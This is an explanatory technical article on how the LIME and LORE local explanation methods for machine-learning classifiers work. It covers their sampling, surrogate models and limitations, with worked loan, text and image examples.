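# LIME and LORE: how local explanation methods work, and why they explain predictions and not models

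## The problem that local explanation methods address

LIME and LORE are methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, short for Local Rule-based Explanations. Both methods run the model on many artificial inputs close to the original input and fit a much simpler model to the outputs. LIME produces a short list of features with weights, and LORE produces if-then rules.

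LIME is still common, though SHAP, which also scores features, is more common. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 7 of 15 experts had used LIME and 8 had used SHAP-based methods. The review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 21 studies that used SHAP and one that used LIME. LORE has a software library, which KDD Lab's *Get Started* page presents as ready for production use, and *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) lists LORE alongside LIME and SHAP.

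### A loan application

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate their method with a loan applicant who is 22, has no job, owns no car and wants to borrow 10,000. A model denies the loan.

A model of this kind is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed set, here "grant" or "deny". The items in the description (age, job, car, amount) are its features. Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 for each label. If the scores always add up to 1, they can be treated as probabilities. Suppose this model gives 0.8 to "deny" and 0.2 to "grant", and the bank refuses every applicant for whom "deny" gets more than 0.5.

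If we hold the job and the car fixed, we can draw a chart with age on one axis and amount on the other, and colour each point by the model's decision. The line where the colour changes is the decision boundary. The probability of "deny" is exactly 0.5 on this line, and a small step across it turns a refusal into a loan. A very simple model has a straight boundary, but a large neural network's boundary can bend, double back and split into separate pieces. A real application may also have hundreds of features, too many to draw on a chart.

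Here f is the bank's model and x is the applicant. The applicant is the instance, the single input whose prediction someone wants to understand. The model's output for her, f(x), can be the probability of "deny" (0.8) or the decision itself ("deny"). LIME usually works with the probability and LORE with the decision. Guidotti and colleagues call a model a black box if its internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for people to interpret. A black box therefore need not be secret, and the bank's own engineers may face one even if they have every number in a neural network. LIME and LORE must be able to send f any number of inputs and collect the outputs.

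The surrogate, written g, is the simple model that a method fits to those outputs. In LIME it is a weighted sum of a few features, and in LORE it is a decision tree, a branching series of tests such as "is the age 25 or less?" that ends in a decision. Both methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain f after training and don't change it. They are also model-agnostic, meaning that they can explain any classifier because they use only its inputs and outputs. A statement about f is local if it describes how f behaves near one instance, as in "This applicant would have got the loan had she been over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less", and global if it describes how f behaves over all inputs, as in "The model refuses most people without a job."

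An explanation of f(x) accounts for the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model rejects an applicant who would have repaid the loan, there can still be a good explanation of why it did so. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, make the same point about their own method, which follows the model even where the model is wrong.

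### Three things that "why" can mean

If the applicant asks why the model refused her, she could be asking for any of the following:

- Which features of her application did this output depend on?
- How does the model behave over all the applications it could receive?
- By what internal steps does the model turn an application into a score, and why did training produce those steps and not others?

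People confuse these questions partly because reading a very simple model answers nearly all of them. Someone who can read a five-line scoring rule knows what happened to this applicant, what would happen to anyone else, and how the computation runs, though not why the bank arrived at that rule. With a black box, answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

What matters for one case can differ from what matters overall, as a small example from Baehrens and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, using the sizes of the petals and sepals. A *setosa* flower falls outside *versicolor* because its petal area is smaller, and a *virginica* flower because its petal area is larger. A global ranking of features can show that petal size is important but not in which direction, since the two directions cancel.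 Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that features important over the whole model may be unimportant near a given instance, and vice versa.

The internal steps are further away still, because two programs can return the same outputs by different computations.

LIME and LORE address the question of what a single output of a model depended on. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as giving a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the instance, such as the words of a text, relate to the model's prediction. Guidotti and colleagues aim for local explanations rather than a description of the overall system. They disregard the black box's internals and assume nothing about how it was built, so their inquiry excludes its training. They also describe reconstructing the black box's "logic", but their evidence is input-output behaviour, so the word can only mean a pattern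 in the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also want a global explanation, and propose to get it by showing users a selection of explained predictions that represent the model well. Whether these local explanations add up to a global one depends on how the model behaves on cases between the selected ones.

Knowing what an output depended on is still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data scores well in testing but fails in a new hospital. A list of the features behind a single prediction would expose the fault, because the ID number would be on it. Guidotti and colleagues also give a legal reason, since they read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring explanations for people subject to automated decisions.

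People may not want this kind of explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports how a group of experts judged explanations, including LORE's, with the GDPR's requirements in mind. Nearly all of them were indifferent to whether the decision had gone for or against the person. One said, "I need to know how the model works", which is a request for one of the other two answers in the list above. Rules about a single applicant can't provide either answer, however many there are.

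### Earlier methods

Before LIME, one line of research tried to describe the whole model at once. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits one decision tree to an entire neural network. It first relabels the training examples with the network's outputs, so that the tree approximates the network and not the original data. It then adds tests to the tree one at a time, using at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests above it and queries the network for their labels. To choose which node to expand next, it multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree, and picks the node with the highest result.

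Craven and Shavlik scored their trees by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the percentage on which the tree gives the correct class. On heart-disease data, the tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. Across four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% for DNA promoter sequences to 95.9% for congressional voting records.

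Those are respectable figures for trees with at most 15 tests, but the networks were tiny by present standards, with one hidden layer of no more than 40 units. Even so, the tree for the promoter task disagreed with its network on about one case in seven. A tree small enough to read has few tests for any one region of the input space, and the applicant cares only about the region around her own case.

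Baehrens and colleagues explained predictions for single instances. For a model f that outputs a probability, their explanation at an instance x is the gradient ∇f(x), which lists the slope of f at x for each feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how fast. In the loan case, a large positive entry for the amount would mean that asking for a little more makes refusal noticeably more probable. Some classifiers output only labels and have no slope to compute, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smooth classifier, in effect a surrogate, to those labels and took its gradient.

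They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. Molecules that contain an epoxide group generally do, and the gradient for that feature was positive for almost all such molecules in the test set. For steroids that contain the group, almost all the gradients were just below zero. Pharmacologists already knew that the group does not have this effect in steroids, so the local explanations had found a real exception that a global ranking would have hidden.

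*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) addresses a different weakness. Several existing methods measured a feature's importance by hiding that feature alone and observing how the prediction changed. The paper shows that this fails on the expression "1 OR 1", whose value is 1. Hiding either input leaves the value at 1, so both inputs seem irrelevant and the result is left unexplained.

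To address this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider every subset of the features. If both inputs are unknown, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value of the expression is 3/4. Learning either input raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the other afterwards adds nothing. Each input therefore contributes 1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes 1/8, and the two contributions sum to the full gain of 1/4. This average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, in practice they estimate the average from a sample. SHAP is also based on Shapley values.

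Like TREPAN, LIME and LORE query the black box and fit a readable surrogate, but only around one instance. LIME is also closely related to gradient methods, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) classes it as an approximate version of the gradient.

### The assumption of local simplicity

Fitting a small model near x makes sense only if f is simpler there than it is overall. According to Guidotti and colleagues, LORE, LIME and Anchors (a rule-based successor to LIME) share the intuition that the decision boundary may be arbitrarily complex over the whole input space but has a high chance of being clear and simple near any given point. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a plane in two colours divided by a crooked border. No straight line separates the colours across the whole plane, but one line separates them quite well close to the instance, and that line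 is the explanation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that a complex model, unlike a linear one, cannot be summarised by a single set of coefficients that holds for every input, but that its behaviour around one sample is easier to describe.

If f is smooth, calculus supports a version of the assumption, since a smooth function looks more and more linear as one zooms in. But LIME and LORE are supposed to work on any f, and many classifiers are not smooth. A classifier built from decision trees jumps at certain values and is constant in between. Close enough to a typical applicant, no change in the inputs affects its output, so there is nothing to explain.

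Baehrens and colleagues ran into this problem with their gradient-based method, which gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. When they approximated a classifier that outputs only labels, a narrow smoothing window matched it most closely but produced zero vectors everywhere except along the boundary. A wider window was less accurate but more useful, because the vectors inside each class pointed towards the other class.

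So the neighbourhood has to be wide enough to reach the boundary and narrow enough for the boundary to be simple inside it. For the loan applicant, it should include some people the model accepts, perhaps a few years older or asking for less, but not people so varied that no short description fits them all. Such a neighbourhood may not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, their linear surrogate may not provide a faithful explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled inputs and reporting the result to the user.

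## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME samples artificial inputs both near the instance and far from it, and lets the near ones count for more when it fits the surrogate. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Describe x as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as its words.
2. Make N artificial inputs by removing random selections of those parts.
3. Run f on each artificial input and record the output.
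4. Give each artificial input a sample weight, which gets smaller the less it resembles x.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the recorded outputs.

The sum contains one number, called a feature weight, for each part it uses, and these weights are the explanation. If the word "refund" gets a weight of +0.2, f's score tended to be about 0.2 higher for samples with "refund" than for comparable samples without it.

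### The interpretable representation

Many models take inputs that people can't interpret. An image classifier typically receives three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier may receive word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. LIME instead explains a prediction in terms of parts that people can recognise. It represents the instance as x′, a list of d′ ones and zeros with one entry for each part. For a text, 1 means that a word is present and 0 that it is absent. For an image, each entry represents a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, and 0 means that LIME has greyed the patch out. The original instance has all its parts, so every entry in its list is 1.

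LIME changes some of the ones to zeros to get a new list z′. The classifier f cannot take this list as input, so LIME turns z′ back into an ordinary text or image z. For example, if the zero stands for the word "not", z is the original text without "not". The classifier then processes z like any other text, including computing its embeddings. The surrogate g receives only z′.

### Sampling

To make one sample, LIME draws a random number and keeps that many randomly selected parts of x. All the numbers are equally likely, so if a text has 50 different words, about half the samples contain fewer than 25 of them. LIME only removes parts, so an explanation can't show that adding a word would have changed f's output.

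*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a slightly different scheme for images, in which a coin toss decides whether each patch is hidden, so every list of ones and zeros is equally likely. One of the paper's photographs has 11 patches, which makes 2,048 possible lists, and only 11 of those hide exactly one patch. Ribeiro and colleagues' Python library, lime, takes 1,000 samples per image by default. For this photograph, about five of those samples would hide a single patch, while nearly half would hide five or six. LIME therefore estimates the effect of hiding one patch mostly from images in which other patches are hidden too.

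The running time depends on N and on the speed of f, but not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took around ten minutes.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) as the solution to a minimisation problem:

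ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is a set of simple models, such as all linear models or all decision trees, and "argmin" picks the member of G with the smallest sum of L and Ω. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x, and the proximity kernel πₓ determines what counts as near. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero feature weights in a linear model. A more complicated g can usually match f better, so lowering L tends to raise Ω.

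The formula leaves nearly everything open, and Ribeiro and colleagues fill it in for linear models. Their surrogate is g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the feature weights of the parts that are present. The library also fits an intercept, a constant that g adds to every prediction. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Because of the square, one error of 0.2 costs as much as four errors of 0.1. The sample weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel:

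πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. A sample identical to x has weight 1, a sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a sample at 2σ has weight below 0.02. Doubling σ raises that last weight to 0.37, so which samples matter depends largely on σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero feature weights and to infinity otherwise, so the task is to find the best weighted sum of K parts. To solve this exactly, LIME would have to try every set of K parts, and a text with 100 different words has about 1.2 billion sets of six. LIME instead uses a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute feature weights. A heavy enough penalty pushes every feature weight to zero.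 As the penalty gets lighter, parts enter the model, and LIME takes the first K. The penalty also shrinks the feature weights of these parts, so LIME discards those values and refits the K parts by least squares without a penalty.

The lime library's method differs slightly from the paper's. According to its documentation, the library defaults to forward selection for K up to 6, adding features to the model one at a time. For larger K, it fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the feature weights somewhat towards zero by penalising the sum of their squares. People who report using LIME have probably run this version rather than the algorithm in the paper.

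### A worked example: "not" and "good"

Suppose a review contains the words "not" and "good", and f gives the probability that the review is positive. This probability is 0.2 with both words, 0.9 without "not", 0.3 without "good" and 0.5 with neither. Deleting "good" from this review raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3.

We can now fit g, with an intercept and a feature weight for each word, to these four points. For simplicity, we assume that LIME samples each version equally often and that K is at least 2. If the four sample weights are equal, least squares gives each word a weight equal to its average effect. Adding "good" changes the score by −0.1 if "not" is there (from 0.3 to 0.2) and by +0.4 if it isn't (from 0.5 to 0.9), an average of +0.15. For "not", the two effects are −0.7 and −0.2, an average of −0.45. The explanation therefore shows "good" as raising the score, although deleting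 it from this review also raises the score.

The next table shows the results of repeating the fit with kernels that give increasing weight to the original review. The sample weights are listed in order for the review with both words, without "not", without "good", and with neither word.

| Sample weights | "not" | "good" | g for the full review (f gives 0.20) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
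| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.01 | −0.67 | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The sign of the weight for "good" depends on the kernel, even though each of these rows is the correct least-squares fit for its sample weights. This happens because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, so a single weight for "good" is a compromise between the two cases. As the kernel narrows, the influence of the version with neither word approaches zero, and the feature weights approach −0.7 and −0.1, the effects of adding each word when the other is already there.

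Suppose each deleted word multiplies the sample weight by the same factor q, so the four weights are 1, q, q and q². The feature weight for "good" is then −0.1 + 0.5q/(1 + q), which is positive if q is above 0.25 and negative if q is below it. If each deletion adds 1 to the squared distance, the exponential kernel gives q = 0.25 when σ is about 0.85. A user who sees only the finished explanation cannot tell whether σ was above or below that value.

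R² is the share of the weighted variation in f's outputs that g reproduces. The library returns it with every explanation, along with g's prediction for x, so users can check the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend. In this example the check is only partly useful, because a high R² shows that g fits the weighted samples but not that they were the right samples to fit. R² rises as the kernel narrows because the sample that fits worst counts for less, and an R² of 0.90, which most people would find reassuring, comes with an explanation in which "good" has no effect.

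The problem also occurs outside toy examples. The documentation of eli5, another Python library that implements LIME, warns that changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse the explanation.

### Text

Text is the simplest case because a word can actually be deleted from the input. According to older documentation, the lime library deletes every occurrence of a word together by default. A second setting treats each occurrence separately, so a word can matter the first time it appears and not the second. The documentation recommends this setting only if the classifier uses word order.

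Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a clearly useful explanation. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave prominent weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data set, which its accuracy did not reveal.

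### Images

Removing part of an image is harder because something has to replace it. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey. Sokol and Flach describe a version that fills each hidden patch with its average colour, and point out that this may hide very little. A patch of blurred background is already close to one colour, so the fill barely changes it. Where patches follow the outlines of objects, the filled image still shows those outlines, and f may recognise the objects from them.

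They demonstrate this on the photograph with 11 patches, which Inception labels "Eskimo dog" with probability 0.83. When they used average colours to hide every patch except the one with the highest feature weight, the probability fell only to 0.77. When they used solid black instead, the network's top answers became Siberian husky (0.59) and chihuahua (0.17). So a LIME weight for a patch partly measures the effect of whatever LIME painted over it.

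The same photograph has a problem similar to that of "not good". Its two most important patches have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Uncovering the second patch when the first is already visible raises the probability by only 0.04, from 0.77 to 0.81, instead of the roughly 0.3 expected from its weight. The patches are neighbours and presumably carry much of the same information, so adding their weights counts it twice.

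The kernel is fairly strict for images. Its default width is 0.25, applied to the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros. An image with a quarter of its patches hidden gets a sample weight of about 0.87, one with half hidden gets about 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden gets about 0.14.

LIME also explains one class at a time. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, Inception's top three labels for a photograph were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21), and LIME fitted a separate surrogate to each. The guitar was acoustic. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the error looked reasonable.

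### Tables

A loan application is a row in a table, and its numbers have no obvious "absent" state. To handle this, LIME cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the training cases (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). An entry in the interpretable representation is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as x and 0 otherwise. For a category such as "has a car", the entry is 1 if the sample has the same value as x.

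Suppose the lowest age bin in the bank's data runs from 18 to 29. The applicant is 22, so LIME's feature weight for her age compares ages 18 to 29 with all older ages. It cannot show the effect of a change from 22 to 27. If the 10,000 she requested falls in a middle bin, the feature weight for the amount compares that bin with smaller and larger loans combined, even if f treats smaller and larger loans quite differently.

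By default, LIME samples well beyond the applicant's surroundings, so only the sample weights make the explanation local. For each numerical feature, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability and then draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution. An artificial applicant is as likely to come from the oldest quarter of the bank's customers as from the youngest. LIME draws each feature separately, so it can also produce a 22-year-old with forty years in the same job. If a user turns the binning off, the library draws values from a normal distribution centred on the training average, unless the user asks it to centre the distribution on x.

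How local the explanation is depends on the kernel width. For tables, lime's documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and so does the line of source code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use lime*. Garreau and von Luxburg omit the square root, which for ten columns would give 7.5 instead of 2.4. The code also takes the square root of the exponential, which makes the kernel exp(−D²/(2σ²)), wider than the paper's kernel for the same σ.

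With binning on, LIME measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros, so D² is the number of features on which the sample and x differ. If they differ on k of the d features, the sample's weight is exp(−0.89 · k/d). Because the default width grows with the number of features, a sample that differs from x on every feature still has a weight of 0.41, however large d is.

This weighting favors nearby cases only very slightly. With ten numerical features, a typical sample differs from x on seven or eight of them and has a weight of about 0.5. Of the 5,000 samples the library takes by default, on average only two would match x on eight or more features. An explanation from these settings is probably closer to a summary of f over the whole training range, in terms of the applicant's bins, than to a description of f near the applicant.

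Users can set a smaller width, but if it is too small, g explains nothing. Garreau and von Luxburg note that with a very small width, only samples in the same bins as x have any influence. Those samples all have the same list, (1, 1, …, 1), so g becomes a constant.

### Limits of the representation and the surrogate

One of the two limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge comes from the interpretable representation. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image. If LIME hides a few patches, the rest are still sepia and the label is likely to stay the same, so no patch's weight can show what the model responds to. More samples or a different kernel would not help, because the overall colour is not one of the parts LIME can switch on and off. Someone who already suspected that sepia mattered could add it to the list of parts.

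The other limit is that the model may be strongly non-linear close to x. For example, "good" may raise the score without "not" and lower it with "not". A narrow kernel can recover the effect of changing each word alone, but a sum of separate word effects can't capture this interaction, whatever the kernel.

### Later changes to the sampling and the surrogate

Researchers have changed almost every part of the procedure. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 14 variants of LIME, including LORE and the one it proposes.

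GLIME keeps the linear surrogate but changes the sampling to address instability and poor local fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute its improvement on both to unbiased sampling. Sampling matters because, when the kernel is narrow and the sampling wide, most samples get almost no weight, and the explanation depends on the few that land near x. But better sampling doesn't let a linear surrogate represent interactions between features, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list the simple surrogate as GLIME's remaining limitation.

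LIMEtree addresses two limitations of LIME, its additive surrogate and its restriction to one class. It replaces the linear surrogate with a regression tree, a decision tree whose branches end in numbers. For "not good", the tree could split first on "not" and then on "good", and its four ends would hold 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, an exact match for f. A reader could see that "good" lowers the score on one side of the first split and raises it on the other. A single tree also predicts the probabilities of several classes, so users need not compare separately fitted surrogates. Sokol and Flach state that a shallow tree can match f perfectly under certain conditions. With many parts, though, a tree that captures every interaction has too many branches to read. For 11 patches, it can require up to 2,048 ends.

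Bouyahia and Kalogeratos designed NDT-LIME for curved decision boundaries in tabular data. An ordinary tree splits the input space with hard thresholds, one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to follow a curve. NDT-LIME first fits an ordinary tree to the samples and converts it into a small neural network that computes the same tests. It then makes the tests gradual, so that "age 25 or less" becomes a smooth transition around 25, and adjusts them all together to reduce LIME's weighted squared loss. They say one can still read a rule by following a path from the top of the tree to the end. But with gradual tests, an input near a threshold goes partly down both branches, so the rule on either branch only approximates what the surrogate computes. The method also takes more computation than fitting a linear model or an ordinary tree.

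## How LORE explains a prediction

LORE uses the black box's decisions to steer its sampling, whereas LIME draws its samples without regard to them. Guidotti and colleagues also replace LIME's weighted sum with a decision tree, and they read the explanation off the tree as if-then rules. For the loan applicant who is 22, has no job or car and wants 10,000, they give these rules:

- Decision rule: if age ≤ 25, job = none and amount > 5,000, then deny.
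- Counterfactual rule: if age > 25 and amount ≤ 5,000, then grant.
- Counterfactual rule: if job = clerk and car = yes, then grant.

The applicant meets every condition of the decision rule. She fails both conditions of each counterfactual rule, so she would need to change two things to meet either one and get a loan.

LORE produces rules like these in four steps:

1. Search for about 500 artificial inputs that are close to x and get the same decision from f.
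2. Search for about 500 that are close to x and get the other decision.
3. Fit a decision tree g to all 1,000 inputs, with f's decisions as the labels.
4. Take the decision rule and the counterfactual rules from the branches of the tree.

### The genetic search

Both searches use a genetic algorithm. An algorithm of this kind keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and makes new candidates by mixing and altering the best. Here the candidates are possible inputs to f, and the two searches differ only in their fitness functions:

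fitness₌(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. In the same-decision search, an input at distance 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if f gives it the same decision as x, and 0.9 if f gives it the other decision. x itself scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so a near copy with the same decision scores higher than an exact copy. In the other-decision search, the input at distance 0.1 scores 0.9 if it gets the same decision as x and 1.9 if it gets the other, and x scores 0.

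Since d is never above 1, every input with the wanted decision scores at least 1, and every other input scores less than 1. Distance therefore only affects the ranking among inputs that get the same decision.

The distance has to combine categories, such as the job, with numbers, such as the age. If h of the m features are categories, it is

d(x, z) = (h/m) · SimpleMatch(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) · NormEuclid(x, z)

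SimpleMatch is the share of categorical features on which x and z differ, and NormEuclid is the straight-line distance over the numerical features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A loan application has two categorical and two numerical features. An artificial applicant who differs from x only in her job is therefore at distance ½ · ½ = 0.25 from x, and scores 1.75 if she gets the wanted decision.

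The choice of distance seems to matter little. When Guidotti and colleagues used cosine distance on the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 borrowers, the tree agreed with f about x in 93.8% of cases, compared with 96.6% with the default distance. They suggest that the tree reduces the effect of such differences because it generalizes from individual inputs to patterns.

Each search starts with 500 copies of x and runs for 10 generations. A generation has three stages:

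- Selection keeps the inputs with the highest fitness.
- Crossover, with probability 0.5, takes two inputs and swaps their values on two random features. If a 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and a 30-year-old employer with an income of 2,000 swap jobs and incomes, the results are a 25-year-old employer with 2,000 and a 30-year-old clerk with 800.
- Mutation, with probability 0.2, replaces some of an input's values with random draws from the values that occur in the data.

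Crossover has no effect in the first generation because all the inputs are identical, so all the early variety comes from mutation. A mutated age is always the age of a real person in the data. But mutation draws each feature separately, so LORE can produce the same unrealistic combinations as LIME.

LORE runs two searches, each scoring 500 inputs at the start and after each of 10 generations. This takes up to 11,000 calls to f, compared with 5,000 for LIME's default on tables.

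LORE has settings, although Guidotti and colleagues describe it as parameter-free and users don't have to choose the number of features, as they do in LIME. The number of generations comes from tests on the German credit data, where fitness levelled off after about 10. The neighbourhood size is a compromise between running time and how often the tree agrees with f about x. The 2018 paper gives a default crossover probability of 0.5. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a 2019 journal version by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, gives 0.7 and cites the same textbook for it.

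### Where the samples end up

The other-decision search concentrates its population near the decision boundary, because the closest inputs with a different decision lie just across it. Guidotti and colleagues show this for a random forest with two features, where the genetic neighbourhood is much denser around the boundary than a uniformly random one.

The same-decision search gives the highest fitness scores to samples right next to x, so it doesn't favour samples near the boundary. If x is far from the boundary, there may be few samples between the two groups. The tree can then put its threshold almost anywhere in the gap, so the rule may be "age ≤ 25" when the actual boundary is at 24 or 27.

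Guidotti and colleagues compared the genetic search with simpler ways to build a neighbourhood, measuring fidelity by an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. Using the 100 real cases closest to x gave 0.855. Adding random inputs raised this to 0.904, and then duplicating inputs until both decisions were equally common raised it to 0.965. The genetic search reached 0.993. Balancing the two decisions thus accounted for a large part of the improvement. The balanced random neighbourhood also did slightly better than the genetic search at matching f's decision on x itself (96.8% against 96.2%). The F1 scores come from the inputs used to fit each tree, so they don't show how the trees would compare on a common set of inputs.

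### From the tree to the rules

LORE fits its tree with YaDT, a version of the standard algorithm C4.5. YaDT starts with all 1,000 neighbours, picks the test that best separates the two decisions, splits the neighbours by that test, and repeats this in each part. LORE uses no proximity kernel, so every neighbour counts equally. The explanation is local only because the neighbours are close to x.

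LORE gets the decision rule by following x down the tree and joining the conditions on its path with "and". The rule's outcome is the decision at the end of the path, g(x), which can differ from f(x). In the about 4% of cases where it does, the rule explains a decision that f did not make.

For the counterfactual rules, LORE lists every path q that ends in the other decision. It then counts the conditions on each path that x violates:

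nf(q, x) = the number of conditions in q that are false for x

LORE keeps the path with the lowest count, or all of them if several tie.

Guidotti and colleagues work through a tree for a second applicant, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree first tests whether the age is 25 or less. For people in that age group it then tests the job, and for clerks it tests whether the income is 900 or less. The decision rule is therefore "if age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny". Four paths end in "grant":

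| Path to "grant" | Conditions the clerk violates | Count |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | income > 900 | 1 |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | job = other | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = other | age > 25, job = other | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | age > 25, income > 1,500 | 2 |

The first two paths become the counterfactual rules. The 2018 paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both. This must be a mistake, because its definition requires a counterfactual rule to end in a different decision from the original. The 2019 article has a nearly identical tree and prints "grant".

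LORE can also turn each counterfactual rule into a counterfactual instance, a version of x changed as little as possible to satisfy the rule. For the clerk, the two instances are a 22-year-old clerk with an income just above 900 and a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800.

The tree predicts that both would get the loan, but f may predict otherwise, and the 2018 algorithm does not check whether it does. In Guidotti and colleagues' experiments, f gave the decision the tree predicted for only about 59% of the counterfactual instances, and for 50% or fewer with the simpler neighbourhoods. The 2019 article's figures are higher, at 78% on the German credit data and 87% on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending.

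### Reading the rules correctly

A decision rule can include conditions that don't affect the prediction. The tree in the example also predicts "deny" for clerks over 25 whose income is 1,500 or less. A clerk with an income of 800 therefore gets "deny" at any age, and "age ≤ 25" is in the rule only because the tree tests age first. A reader could easily conclude from the rule that the clerk's youth counted against them.

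Counterfactual rules have the opposite problem, because people may drop conditions that do matter. Guidotti and colleagues shorten the first one to "if income > 900, then grant" in the 2019 article. This is fine as advice to the 22-year-old clerk, but as a general rule it is false even for the tree, which refuses a 30-year-old clerk with an income of 1,000.

The count of violated conditions also doesn't reflect how hard each change is to make. Earning another 100 and getting a different job each count as one change. In an example from COMPAS, LORE explains a "high risk" prediction for an African-American defendant, and one of its counterfactual rules changes only the defendant's race. The defendant can't act on such a rule, but the 2019 article points out that a judge could use it to discover bias in the model.

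### How the design differs from LIME's

Balanced sampling helps most when one decision is rare near x. Suppose the bank would accept only 1% of the applicants who resemble x. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them, and a tree that predicted "deny" for everyone would be right 99% of the time. LORE tries to find 500 accepted applicants, so the tree has to separate the two groups to be accurate. But the neighbourhood then no longer shows how common each decision is around x.

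The tree can also represent interactions, such as the one between "not" and "good", which LIME's weighted sum cannot. But unlike LIMEtree's regression tree, it predicts f's decision and not its probability. Deleting "good" from the "not good" review raises the probability that the review is positive from 0.2 to 0.3. If f calls a review positive when this probability is above 0.5, the decision stays negative, so LORE's rules don't reflect the rise. For the same reason, LORE treats an applicant whom f refuses with probability 0.51 the same as one whom it refuses with probability 0.99.

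The length of a LORE explanation depends on the tree. On the German credit data, decision rules had 2.2 conditions on average. The thresholds for numeric features come from the tree, so LORE doesn't need the bins that LIME uses for tabular data.

LIME and LORE can pick out quite different features. The 2019 article uses both to explain one German borrower's result. LORE's rule uses the credit amount, the absence of other debtors and the credit history. LIME gives weights to five features, of which only credit history also appears in LORE's rule. Guidotti and colleagues argue that a rule is easier to follow than a list of weights, but they did not test this on people, and the 2018 paper lists such experiments as future work.

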